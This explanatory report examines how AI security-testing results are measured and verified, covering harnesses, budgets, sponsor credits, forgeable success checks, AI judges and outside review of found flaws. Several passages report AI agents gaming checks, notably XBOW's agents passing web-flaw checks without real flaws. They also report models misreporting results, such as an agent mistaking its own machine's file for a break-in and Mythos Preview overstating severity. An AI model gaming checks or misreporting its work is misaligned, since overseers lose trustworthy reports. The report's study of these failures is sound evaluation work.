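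The effect of a harness is easier to see when the model stays the same. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The games have nothing to do with security, but few security studies isolate the harness so well. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for different amounts of reasoning, shown here with the costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

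| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with OpenAI's features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its reasoning effort set to none in OpenAI's preferred harness than at maximum effort in the standard one, and it cost less. So a higher score doesn't always reflect higher spending, and a badly suited harness can waste a large budget.

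In July, OpenAI had complained that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint is reasonable, because a test that removes a model's memory is a poor guide to how a product with memory will perform. OpenAI also recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with its preferred settings, which is more self-serving.

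ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the other harness measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how one such comparison, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, spread widely, including through the outlet's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra was still far ahead, but by 55 points rather than 92.

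### What a bigger budget buys

The clearest recent example of how to report a budget also comes from mathematics. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Each attempt had a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and a solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none.

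Further attempts with Astra used larger budgets and various changes to the harness. Over all attempts, it solved five problems. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000 and the whole effort over $220,000, so about eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. Both results are true, but only the fixed-budget result is a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) repeats this warning directly below the table of extra solutions.

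An average success rate would mislead because Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It solved none of the other 56 problems in 172 attempts. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, one would expect the successes to cover about a dozen problems rather than five, though this is only a rough check because the attempts had different budgets. The failures don't prove much about any single problem either, since three failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 63%.

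Adamczewski and Bloom also had to correct a budget error. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when they ran the test, so their software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. They recalculated every cost and removed a solution that had cost $405, which lowered the score from three to two. They acknowledged that the correction was imperfect, because the model had received the wrong figure for its remaining budget and might have paced itself differently with the right one.

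Companies that announce discoveries rarely give this much detail. Adamczewski and Bloom called such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". For example, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't disclose how many or what the failures cost. A security company's list of credited CVEs also omits the number of failed attempts and their cost.

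The missing attempts matter more as successes accumulate. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists the official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outside solutions separately. Quoting "17 of 68" as an AI score would combine all three, and the outside solutions need not involve AI.

Budgets also matter when a system doesn't use them up. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far AI models could get with 41 known flaws in V8, which runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It graded 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each run could last up to 300 turns, with one round of thinking and one use of a tool per turn.

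In November, Kang, Gwon and Park (*Stopping Is Not the Limit*, 2026) raised the limit to 2,000 turns and ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Without intervention, the models ended more than 90% of their runs before using up the budget, either by giving up or by declaring that they had finished. When the researchers made them continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4. In 43 cases, DeepSeek later achieved something it had declared impossible.

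A test that ends when the model gives up can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. The vendor may advertise a limit of 2,000 turns even though most runs ended well before it. But the gains from continuing soon shrank, with DeepSeek gaining an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. On the 21 flaws for which the researchers compared costs, continuing raised the average cost of a DeepSeek run from $0.21 to $3.36.

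The study also makes an unequal comparison. With further changes to the harness, MiMo reached 67.0% on a measure that combines three runs, and the abstract presents this as higher than the 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. MiMo had up to 2,000 turns per run, while GPT-5.5 had 300. Kang and colleagues gave both limits and noted in an appendix that the difference affects the comparison. They work at universities, so this kind of comparison can reach an abstract even when the researchers have no product to sell.

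### Who pays for the attempts

A vendor that funds its own study can keep paying for more attempts until it gets a result it likes. If a model's developer funds the study instead, usually by providing free credits, it may influence which models the vendor tests thoroughly.

ExploitBench is a good example because the credits were large and the paper discloses them. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley credits to test its models, and a separate collaboration agreement gave them access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run in the main test, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and less than a dollar for the cheapest model. At the paper's average costs, the headline runs come to about $82,000 for Anthropic's four models and about $25,000 for the other five. If the credits covered all the runs of Anthropic's models, the company supplied about three-quarters of the model time by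 value.

Anthropic's model, Mythos Preview, also did best. It ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, while none of the eight public models did so on any. GPT-5.5 did so once, in a separate test with OpenAI's own coding tool. Free credits cannot easily explain so large a gap, because every model had the same number of turns and an automatic check decided each success, although a win for the sponsor's product may recall the drug trials. Other models have since caught up. OpenAI claims 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, and the software developer Simon Willison gives 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would need to know the turn limit and the number of runs behind these percentages to compare them with the earlier results.

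Lee and Brumley stated that Anthropic had "no involvement in the measurements themselves or interpretation of results". There is no particular reason to doubt this, but it doesn't rule out less direct influence. They needed access from Anthropic to get their most striking result, and researchers who want to test the next unreleased model have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a company that organises outside security testing, so Anthropic's credits aren't the only commercial interest to consider.

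The statement also doesn't address how much testing each model received. Lee and Brumley ran Anthropic's models five times on each flaw and the others three times. They properly used only the first three runs in the headline results and disclosed the other two, which protects the comparison more than any assurance about influence could. The headline figures count a capability if any run achieved it, so two extra runs could have given Anthropic's models an advantage. A model with a one-in-three chance per run has a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs and an 87% chance in five.

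A benchmark's sponsor may also see its questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems in the version Epoch AI used to test GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI held back the other 20 problems and their solutions so it can check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the 28 that OpenAI has seen.

### The figures a report needs

If Harrow wants readers to trust a success rate, its report should include:

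- The number of attempts and successes for each target. Forty successes could mean that 40 programs fell once each or that four fell every time, and a customer would want to know which.
- The total cost, including failed attempts and any development runs on the same targets. If staff helped the system along or reviewed its results, Harrow should give their hours as well.
- The stopping rule, which Harrow should fix in advance. It should cover when each attempt ends (after a set number of turns, a sum of money or the model's own decision to quit) and when the whole study ends. Otherwise Harrow could keep going until it reached the top of a leaderboard and publish that day.
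- The number of discarded runs, with reasons. Some runs fail because a server crashes, and it's reasonable to leave those out. But if each of 100 programs has a 40% chance of falling, and Harrow repeats the whole test five times and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report about 46% rather than 40%.
- The budget for each rival, in more than one unit. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same number of turns, so that high prices or slow servers wouldn't count against it. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but an attacker with a fixed sum of money faces a different choice. One average run of Mythos Preview cost as much as four of GPT-5.5, or about 20 of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool.

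## Deciding whether an exploit worked

Harrow announced 40 exploits because its success check accepted 40. If the check were faulty, the number would be wrong even if nobody had lied. Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reviews ten popular tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seven had flaws in how they checked whether an agent had succeeded. Fixing one of them, the security benchmark CVE-Bench, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

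### What each kind of check observes

The simplest check is whether the program crashes. The operating system or a debugging tool records the crash, so the check doesn't depend on the attacker's word. But a crash alone isn't a break-in, and it doesn't show which flaw caused it.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, measured how much the choice of check matters. They asked AI agents to trigger 344 known flaws, then scored the same runs in three ways. One rule accepted any crash. A stricter rule required a crash on the flawed version and a clean exit on the repaired one. The third check was an AI judge that read the results from the flawed, repaired and latest versions. The researchers also reviewed the results by hand. These are the totals for the 103 flaws in V8, the Chrome component that also featured in ExploitBench:

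| Model | Any crash | Crash before repair only | AI judge | Hand review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 | 23 |

Opus 4.6 tied with GPT-5.4 under the crash rule, beat it by one under the stricter rule, and trailed by 13 after the hand review. Nineteen of Opus 4.6's 42 credited crashes came from something other than the intended flaw. The stricter rule wrongly rejected 31 of GPT-5.5's 49 valid solutions. It rejects a solution, for example, if the repaired program ends with a harmless error. CyberGym, the benchmark on which TrendAI scored 97%, uses the same kind of rule, but it can't have wrongly rejected many of TrendAI's solutions, because only 3% of the tasks went uncredited.

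A crash check can also count inputs that work only with rights the attacker would not have. When Lee and colleagues first tested Linux flaws, they ran every input with administrator rights. They later found that 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 successes on flaws that ordinary users could reach failed without those rights.

A planted secret is harder to fake. The tester hides a random string, often called a *flag* or *canary*, where only a successful attacker could read it, and the AI system has to return it. XBOW, which sells AI security testing, says in *Validate results with canary tokens* that it gives the test only the secret's location and its hash, a fingerprint that can confirm a correct answer without revealing it.

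Capturing the secret proves that the system got in, but not how. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 known flaws to exploit. GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets, but only 120 of them through the flaw it had been given. Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 of them through the given flaw. The other break-ins still show considerable skill, but a vendor who reported GPT-5.5's result as "210 of 898 flaws exploited" would be wrong.

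Text matching means searching the target's reply for words or codes that suggest the exploit worked. It takes little effort and works on systems where the tester can't plant anything. But the target writes the reply, so a harmless server can set off a check for the word "password" by replying that it never returns passwords. The agent may also misread what it has done. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) showed an agent that seemed to have broken into a server but had actually read the password file on its own machine.

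An AI judge can read the record of a run and consider questions that fixed checks can't cover, such as which flaw the attacker used. But Lee and Brumley preferred fixed checks in ExploitBench because a model may claim to have reached a stage of an exploit without demonstrating it.

Wang and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether each captured secret came through the intended flaw. They first tested two judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, against human labels on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the humans every time, while the Claude judge wrongly accepted two runs. For most models, both judges scored each run and people settled the disagreements. But only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so an Anthropic model alone decided how many successes to credit to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model. At the error rate from the 58-run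 test, the Claude judge would have wrongly credited Mythos Preview with about five successes. Even three times that rate would not erase Mythos Preview's lead of 37 successes over GPT-5.5.

A human reviewer can notice things that the other checks miss. Dolan-Gavitt pointed out that many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file, so an agent that retrieves a planted secret from one may not have found a flaw. But people are slow and expensive, and they tend to see what they expect. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that doctors who know a test was positive may search more carefully for signs of disease. The hand review in *SEC-bench Pro* may have a similar problem, because the researchers used the AI judge's verdicts to choose which cases to inspect. If the reviewers knew those verdicts, the judge's reported precision of 99.1% may be somewhat too high.

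### Why a small error rate matters so much

Suppose Harrow's scanner examines 10,000 units of code, such as functions, and 20 of them contain a flaw. The scanner detects 80% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound units.

- True reports: 80% of 20, or 16.
- False reports: 2% of 9,980, or about 200.
- Precision: 16 out of 216, or about 7%.

Harrow's staff could sort through all 216 reports and announce only the 16 real flaws. Readers wouldn't learn that the staff had thrown out 200 false reports, or that the scanner had missed four flaws. A customer who bought the scanner would have to do the same sorting, which at an hour per report would take 13.5 hours for each real flaw. Harrow could also advertise the scanner's 2% false alarm rate, which sounds excellent even though 200 of the 216 reports were false.

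Dolan-Gavitt, who works for XBOW, made the same point with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate, only about 1% of people who test positive have the disease. He argued that flaws are also rare, so a check of whether an exploit worked has to be extremely accurate. XBOW therefore asks its agents for evidence and verifies it with non-AI software.

This is a strong argument for strict checks. If Harrow added a second check that rejected 99% of the false alarms and kept every real flaw, the 200 false reports would fall to two and precision would rise to 89%. In practice, a stricter check also tends to reject real flaws. For example, to confirm that an agent can read a server's files, XBOW could ask for one request that returns a well-known file, or for a script that returns any file the tester names. Dolan-Gavitt said accepting the request lets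 through more false alarms, while requiring the script misses more real flaws.

Large studies need even better checks. In one project, XBOW attacked each program 100 times for each of up to four types of flaw. Testing 1,000 programs this way would take up to 400,000 attempts. If a check wrongly accepted one failed attempt in 10,000, it would produce up to about 40 false findings.

The "zero false positives" in the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk is a goal rather than a measured result. He said that intended behaviour can still be mistaken for a flaw, and that flaws in a program's business rules are hard to check automatically. XBOW (2026) says most of its checks are fixed rules, but it compares findings about complex business rules with a generated description of the likely threats.

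### A company's audit of its own checks

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, examined the checks in a pipeline developed by OmiCore, a Japanese security company. When a check accepts a finding, the pipeline labels it "confirmed by observation", and the security team may then treat it as fact. Fujiyama and Shamim asked whether the system under test could trigger that label without having a flaw. An attacker might do this to push a fake problem to the top of the team's queue.

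The pipeline had fifteen such checks, and nine could be fooled. All nine relied on some feature of the target's reply, such as its text, status code or response time. The other six relied on a secret the tester had created for that run, a connection back to the tester's own machine, or a separate look at what the server had stored. A check's complexity made no difference, as one with fourteen fixed terms could not be fooled but one with a single time threshold could.

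Fujiyama and Shamim turned this into a criterion. A check can be fooled if data that the attacker controls reaches the decision and the attacker can know the value that settles it. Anyone with the source code can work out whether both conditions hold before attacking the check.

A criterion based on fifteen checks might fit only those fifteen. The authors therefore predicted the results for sixteen more, and recorded a hash of their predictions before writing any attacks. With the attacker they had originally specified, 13 of the 16 predictions were correct. After one prediction failed, they gave the attacker an extra power, and with that change all 16 were correct, with twelve checks failing and four holding. They reported both scores, but the first is fairer. Outsiders also have to trust the authors about the timing, since a hash printed alongside the results can't prove when they made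 the predictions.

The authors then examined public templates for Nuclei, a widely available scanner. The templates contained 12,203 checks by 1,611 contributors. The authors excluded checks that gave a false alarm on a harmless page and checks they couldn't attack or evaluate, then scored the remaining 10,925. The criterion predicted that 10,340 of these could be fooled, and an automated program fooled 10,325.

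The resulting accuracy of 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because the remaining 585 checks counted as correct predictions by definition, and a check that looks for a phrase will accept any reply containing it. The researchers also worked from the templates' written rules and never ran the templates against live servers. About 96% of the 12,203 checks relied only on data from the scanned server, which is a more useful result because it shows that the weakness extends well beyond OmiCore.

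Replacing the rules with AI judges only partly solved the problem. A fixed rule failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the reply, while the judges that failed typically did so at around 50%. Three of the eight judges hardly changed their verdicts. The judges were fairly small open-weight models, so leading commercial models might do better or worse. The worst option was to accept a finding if either the rule or a panel of judges confirmed it, since the attacker then only had to fool the weaker of the two.

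To fix this, the authors confirmed a finding only if one of the six robust checks accepted it or at least two of the weaker ones agreed. This cut the attacker's success rate from 97% to 0% over 1,932 altered replies, but it also confirmed only 7 of the 39 findings that the original checks had confirmed. The authors therefore added a third verdict, "escalate", which sends uncertain findings to a person, so that no finding was lost. They claimed this takes up analysts' time only during an attack, but by their own figures, 32 of the 39 findings would go to a person even without one.

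The repair fails if the scanned server is hostile. The test sends the server both the secret and the address for the return connection, so the server can use them to fake a success. A hostile server could fool all of the public templates this way. This should rarely affect a study like Harrow's, because ordinary open-source programs aren't trying to fool a scanner. The problem matters more to a customer who scans unfamiliar servers.

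Shamim works for OmiCore, and Fujiyama is a graduate student who volunteers there. Their finding that nine of the company's checks could be fooled deserves extra weight because it runs against the company's interest. Their other claims deserve ordinary scrutiny, because OmiCore benefits from showing that it has a fix and that other scanners share the problem. Nine out of fifteen also shouldn't be read as an industry rate, since about 84% of the evidence pool came from one application and the pipeline's own checks determined which findings counted as real.

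The authors released the records behind their figures and tables, but they offer the code only on request and may restrict the parts that carry out attacks. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders would need the company's cooperation to repeat the audit of the fifteen checks. They could repeat the analysis of the public templates with their own software.

### When one company writes both the pipeline and the check

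Harrow's engineers are more likely to be misled by their own work than by a hostile server. Suppose they compare two versions of the scanner. Version A really exploits 30 programs, and the check wrongly accepts 2 more, for a total of 32. Version B really exploits 25, and the check wrongly accepts 12, for a total of 37. The engineers see only the totals, so they keep version B. After many rounds, they may have a scanner that has become very good at passing Harrow's check without getting better at breaking into software.

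Researchers may also adjust the check. They investigate and loosen the rule when it rejects an exploit they believe is real, but they have little reason to investigate when it accepts a false one, because that raises their score. Each correction can be sensible, yet together the corrections push the score upwards.

AI agents can find these weaknesses on their own. Dolan-Gavitt described three times when XBOW's agents passed a check for a common web flaw without finding one. In one case, XBOW had switched off a browser security rule in its own checking software. He said that planted secrets resist this cheating fairly well, but that checks that don't need the target's cooperation are harder to secure.

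Harrow can't show that its check is accurate by testing it on cases the check itself labelled. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that it makes a test look more accurate than it is. OmiCore's original rules had a perfect score for finding real flaws because the same rules had determined which flaws counted as real. In a pilot, Fujiyama and Shamim gave an AI reader 44 cases without the pipeline's conclusions, and one of the rules matched the reader's judgments on only 73% of them. They have prepared cases for two human experts, who have not yet labelled them.

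Running the check again doesn't solve this either. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a grader can be perfectly consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Fujiyama and Shamim's AI judges gave the same answer at least 94% of the time when asked again, but replacing members of the panel changed its verdict in 6 of 34 cases.

### Making the check more trustworthy

One remedy is to hide which system produced a result from the person or AI model that judges it. Medical trials offer some evidence that this works. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares trials in which assessors knew who had received the treatment with trials in which they didn't. For yes-or-no outcomes that required judgment, odds ratios were 36% lower when assessors knew, which made the treatments look better. There was almost no difference in an analysis that combined subjective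 and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also finds that assessors who know the treatment may exaggerate its benefits, but rates most of this evidence as low in certainty.

Blinding would matter little for Harrow when a planted secret decides the result, and much more when someone has to judge which flaw an exploit used. Blinding can also fail, because a model's writing style may reveal which system produced a record. Even a blinded judge still applies whatever definition of success Harrow supplies.

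Harrow could also rely on evidence that neither the target nor its own agent can write. In *Ulysses* (2026), for example, the agent can't access the ports where the checking software listens for signs of a successful attack, so it can't fake one. But someone still has to make sure there is no other way to cheat. *Antiproof* (2026) did this by reviewing every test environment by hand, which takes a lot of work with hundreds of targets. Harrow also can't plant secrets on someone else's servers without the owner's cooperation.

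The remaining option is for people to audit a random sample of the check's verdicts, which has to include both acceptances and rejections. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), the auditors reran 100 attacks that an automatic check had accepted, and all 100 worked. This is good evidence that false acceptances are uncommon, although 100 successes in a random sample would be consistent with an error rate of about 3%. The auditors also took equal numbers from five types of flaw, so the result may not apply to other types. An audit of accepted attacks also can't show how many real ones the check rejected. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors who mainly verify positive results overestimate how often the test detects the disease in patients who have it.

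Auditing rejections is harder because real successes among them may be rare. If 2% of Harrow's rejected attempts had really worked, a random sample of 50 could easily include none of them. Lee and colleagues narrowed their search to rejected inputs that had caused a genuine crash, since an input that causes no crash can't have triggered the kind of flaw they were studying. That left 132 of the 3,486 inputs their AI judge had rejected. They inspected all 132 and found 13 valid solutions. Such an easy filter may not exist for other kinds of flaw.

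Even a well-designed audit leaves some uncertainty. *FORGE* (2026) used one company's model to carry out the attacks and another company's to judge them, which reduces the risk that the two share the same blind spots. An audit of 91 verdicts found that 92.3% were valid (95% confidence interval 84.8% to 96.9%), so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Auditors employed by Harrow may also share the company's view of what counts as an exploit, whereas a program's maintainers can reject a finding that everyone at Harrow believes.

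## Checking the outputs: maintainers, bug bounties and hired reviewers

Claude Mythos Preview reported a flaw in Temporal, open-source software that companies use to run long chains of tasks, and rated it Critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw at 2.3 out of 10, or Low. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could only interfere with tasks they knew about. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-5199.

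People outside Anthropic therefore confirmed that its model had found a real flaw, and corrected the model's view of how dangerous it was. This is output verification at its best. But a finding goes through several steps on its way to a public list, and each step confirms something different:

- The maintainer replies. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a report as "acknowledged" once this happens, so an acknowledgement only shows that somebody answered.
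- The maintainer changes the code. This is good evidence that something was wrong with it, but not that an attacker could have used it. Engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it, as Chris Nims of the bank Capital One pointed out at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026).
- A numbering authority assigns a CVE. The authority is often the organisation that makes the software, but some flaws fall outside every authority's area. An authority of last resort may then have to decide on incomplete information, so a CVE doesn't always mean that the maintainers agreed.
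- Someone scores the severity. The score is a judgment about how much damage an attacker could do and what they would need first.
- The public notice credits whoever reported the flaw. The credit doesn't show how much of the work an AI system did, or how many of the finder's other reports were wrong.

Temporal was one of several such cases. By May 2026, 27 of Mythos Preview's findings had CVEs. The model had rated eight of them Critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. The model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 findings and understated the severity of one.

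Even a correct high score doesn't prove that anyone can exploit a flaw. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* counts 185 CVEs that AI systems discovered and finds public exploits for 29 of them, or about 16%, compared with 4.1% of all CVEs from 2026. The security company reasonably presents this as a reason to take AI-discovered flaws seriously, but about 84% of them had no public exploit. Companies that hunt for flaws with AI also tend to search widely used software, which may explain some of the higher rate.

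### AISLE's public record

AISLE relies heavily on this process. Fort wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company is "not grading our own homework" because its claims rest on public security notices and CVE credits. AISLE listed 261 CVEs in 67 projects in early July 2026 and 381 in 105 projects by early September.

OpenSSL published 23 flaws in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and credited AISLE, a start-up in Prague, with 20 of them. This is strong evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws, because OpenSSL's maintainers have no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own software.

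The record is weaker evidence for Fort's more ambitious claim, that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws. He counted three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE against one for Anthropic in OpenSSL's April release. According to Fort, AISLE had reported Anthropic's one OpenSSL flaw first and had written the fix. In FreeBSD, however, two of the three CVEs that Anthropic (2026) lists on its public dashboard come from a single finding, so the count could be 3–3 by CVE or 3–2 in AISLE's favor by finding.

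Fort also argued that Mythos Preview had probably not found AISLE's three FreeBSD flaws, because the public notices credit only AISLE. But the notices show only that Anthropic hadn't reported the flaws in time to share the credit, and the model may still have found them. By November Anthropic had almost 38,000 candidate findings, and outside reviewers had examined fewer than 6,400, so a FreeBSD flaw could easily have been among the rest. Fort acknowledged that both companies might have private findings, so he limited his comparison to the public record.

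A company's CVE count depends heavily on which software it examines, as AISLE's monthly totals show. AISLE listed 66 CVEs for September, 87 for October and 142 for the first ten days of November. Of those 142, 125 were in the video software FFmpeg. Thirty-four of the FFmpeg flaws had high severity scores, while many of the rest were crashes, endless loops or memory leaks. The November increase came from this one large batch, so AISLE's system probably didn't become several times better that month.

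### The Berkeley count

Fort's other outside evidence is the Berkeley Vulnerability Initiative, the university tracker he cited to his critics in April. It counts public CVEs credited to AI agents and ranks the organisations behind them in eight categories. By Fort's account, AISLE came first in three: the total number of confirmed flaws, the variety of flaws, and coverage of the types the non-profit MITRE considers most dangerous. Anthropic and Google each came first in one.

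It helps that AISLE doesn't do the counting. But the Initiative can only count flaws that are public and that someone has attributed to AI, and the attribution isn't always obvious. According to AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, the company reported some of its early curl flaws under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater", so anyone counting from the names alone might have missed them.

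All three of AISLE's winning categories also reward volume, since a company with 300 credited flaws will usually cover more types than one with 30. And because the categories come from public CVE data, they can't reflect rejected reports, the cost of the search or the number of programs each company examined. It is reasonable to measure who has the largest and most varied public record, as these rankings do, but that doesn't show which system would find more flaws in the same software for the same money.

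The same caution applies to the types of flaw found. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* cites the Initiative's data to answer sceptics who expected AI to do better on memory errors than on web flaws. The most common type in the data was cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. This shows that AI systems can find such flaws, but cross-site scripting might be the most common type because companies scanned a lot of web applications.

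### Fifty confirmed flaws

Suppose two vendors each publish a list of 50 confirmed flaws, but the first sent maintainers 60 reports and the second sent 5,000. The lists look equally impressive, even though 83% of the first vendor's reports were right and only 1% of the second's were. If a maintainer needs half an hour to check each report, the first vendor used 30 hours of maintainers' time and the second used 2,500.

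Even the number of reports can mislead, because the vendor with 60 may have paid staff to throw out thousands of bad ones first.

A list of confirmed flaws also leaves out the flaws the system missed, the money spent, the help people gave, and whether a competitor would have done as well on the same software. AISLE's list, for example, omits the number of reports that didn't end in a CVE. However many outsiders confirm the items on such a list, they show only that those flaws exist.

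### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW has published more of its failures. In 2025 it entered its AI system on HackerOne, a platform where organisations run programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. The system ranked first in the US and later, according to XBOW (2025), first worldwide. The people running each programme judged the reports, and they have good reason to be strict when they pay for valid ones.

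XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of its roughly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Excluding the 158 undecided reports leaves 886 verdicts. If only resolved reports count as successes, XBOW succeeded in 15% of cases. Adding triaged reports raises the rate to 49%, and adding duplicates raises it to 72%. There is a case for including duplicates, because they are usually real flaws that someone else reported first. XBOW could truthfully quote any of these rates if it explained what it counted as a success.

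XBOW claimed that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures show that 245 reports were classed as informative or not applicable. XBOW partly explained this by saying that many of the informative reports concerned types of flaw that the programme's rules excluded. Some of those flaws may well have been real, but that doesn't mean every owner confirmed them.

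XBOW described its findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed them all before submission because HackerOne requires this for automated tools. XBOW didn't say how many findings the team rejected. The acceptance rates therefore reflect the combined work of XBOW's software and staff.

The ranking is weaker evidence of skill than the table. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once, and it built a scoring system to pick the most promising targets from the hundreds of thousands available. A human competitor can't work on that scale. First place shows that XBOW submitted a great many acceptable reports, which is commercially valuable, but a good human tester might still beat it on any one application.

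### Anthropic's hired reviewers

Anthropic instead paid outside security contractors to check its model's findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The paper added that, if this held for the remaining findings, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

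Anthropic chose and paid the contractors, and sent them its most severe findings rather than a random sample. Their agreement with the model would also be stronger evidence if they rated each flaw before seeing its rating.

A larger review found less agreement with the model's severity ratings. Anthropic later reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, nearly all of them assessed by one of six outside firms. The reviewers judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 to be high or critical. They therefore rated 31% of the real flaws below high, whereas the earlier 89% agreement would suggest about a tenth. Reports may have been selected differently for the two reviews, but the earlier figure was a poor guide to the later results.

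Still, reviewers on Anthropic's payroll produced these disappointing numbers, and Anthropic published them. Hired reviewers can be useful even though the client picks them. The harder problem is how much they have time to review. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
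| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But they reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and there is little reason to expect the rest to be real as often. Echo, a software supply-chain company, made this point about the May figures, when the firms had reviewed 1,900 of about 23,000 candidates. It argued that Anthropic probably hadn't picked the 1,900 at random, so the success rate might describe only the best candidates.

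Anthropic also defines a real flaw generously, counting flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the code. Anthropic disclosed this and called the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. In November, only 12% of the flaws it had reported had patches, and maintainers may not have reached many of the others yet.

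Unlike AISLE and XBOW, Anthropic gives the number of candidates, so readers can see how far the checking has got and roughly how much remains unknown.

### Proving that a secret file existed

Anthropic can't publish most of these flaws until the maintainers have had time to fix them, because attackers would use the details. Carlini and colleagues tried to make themselves accountable in the meantime with *hash commitments*.

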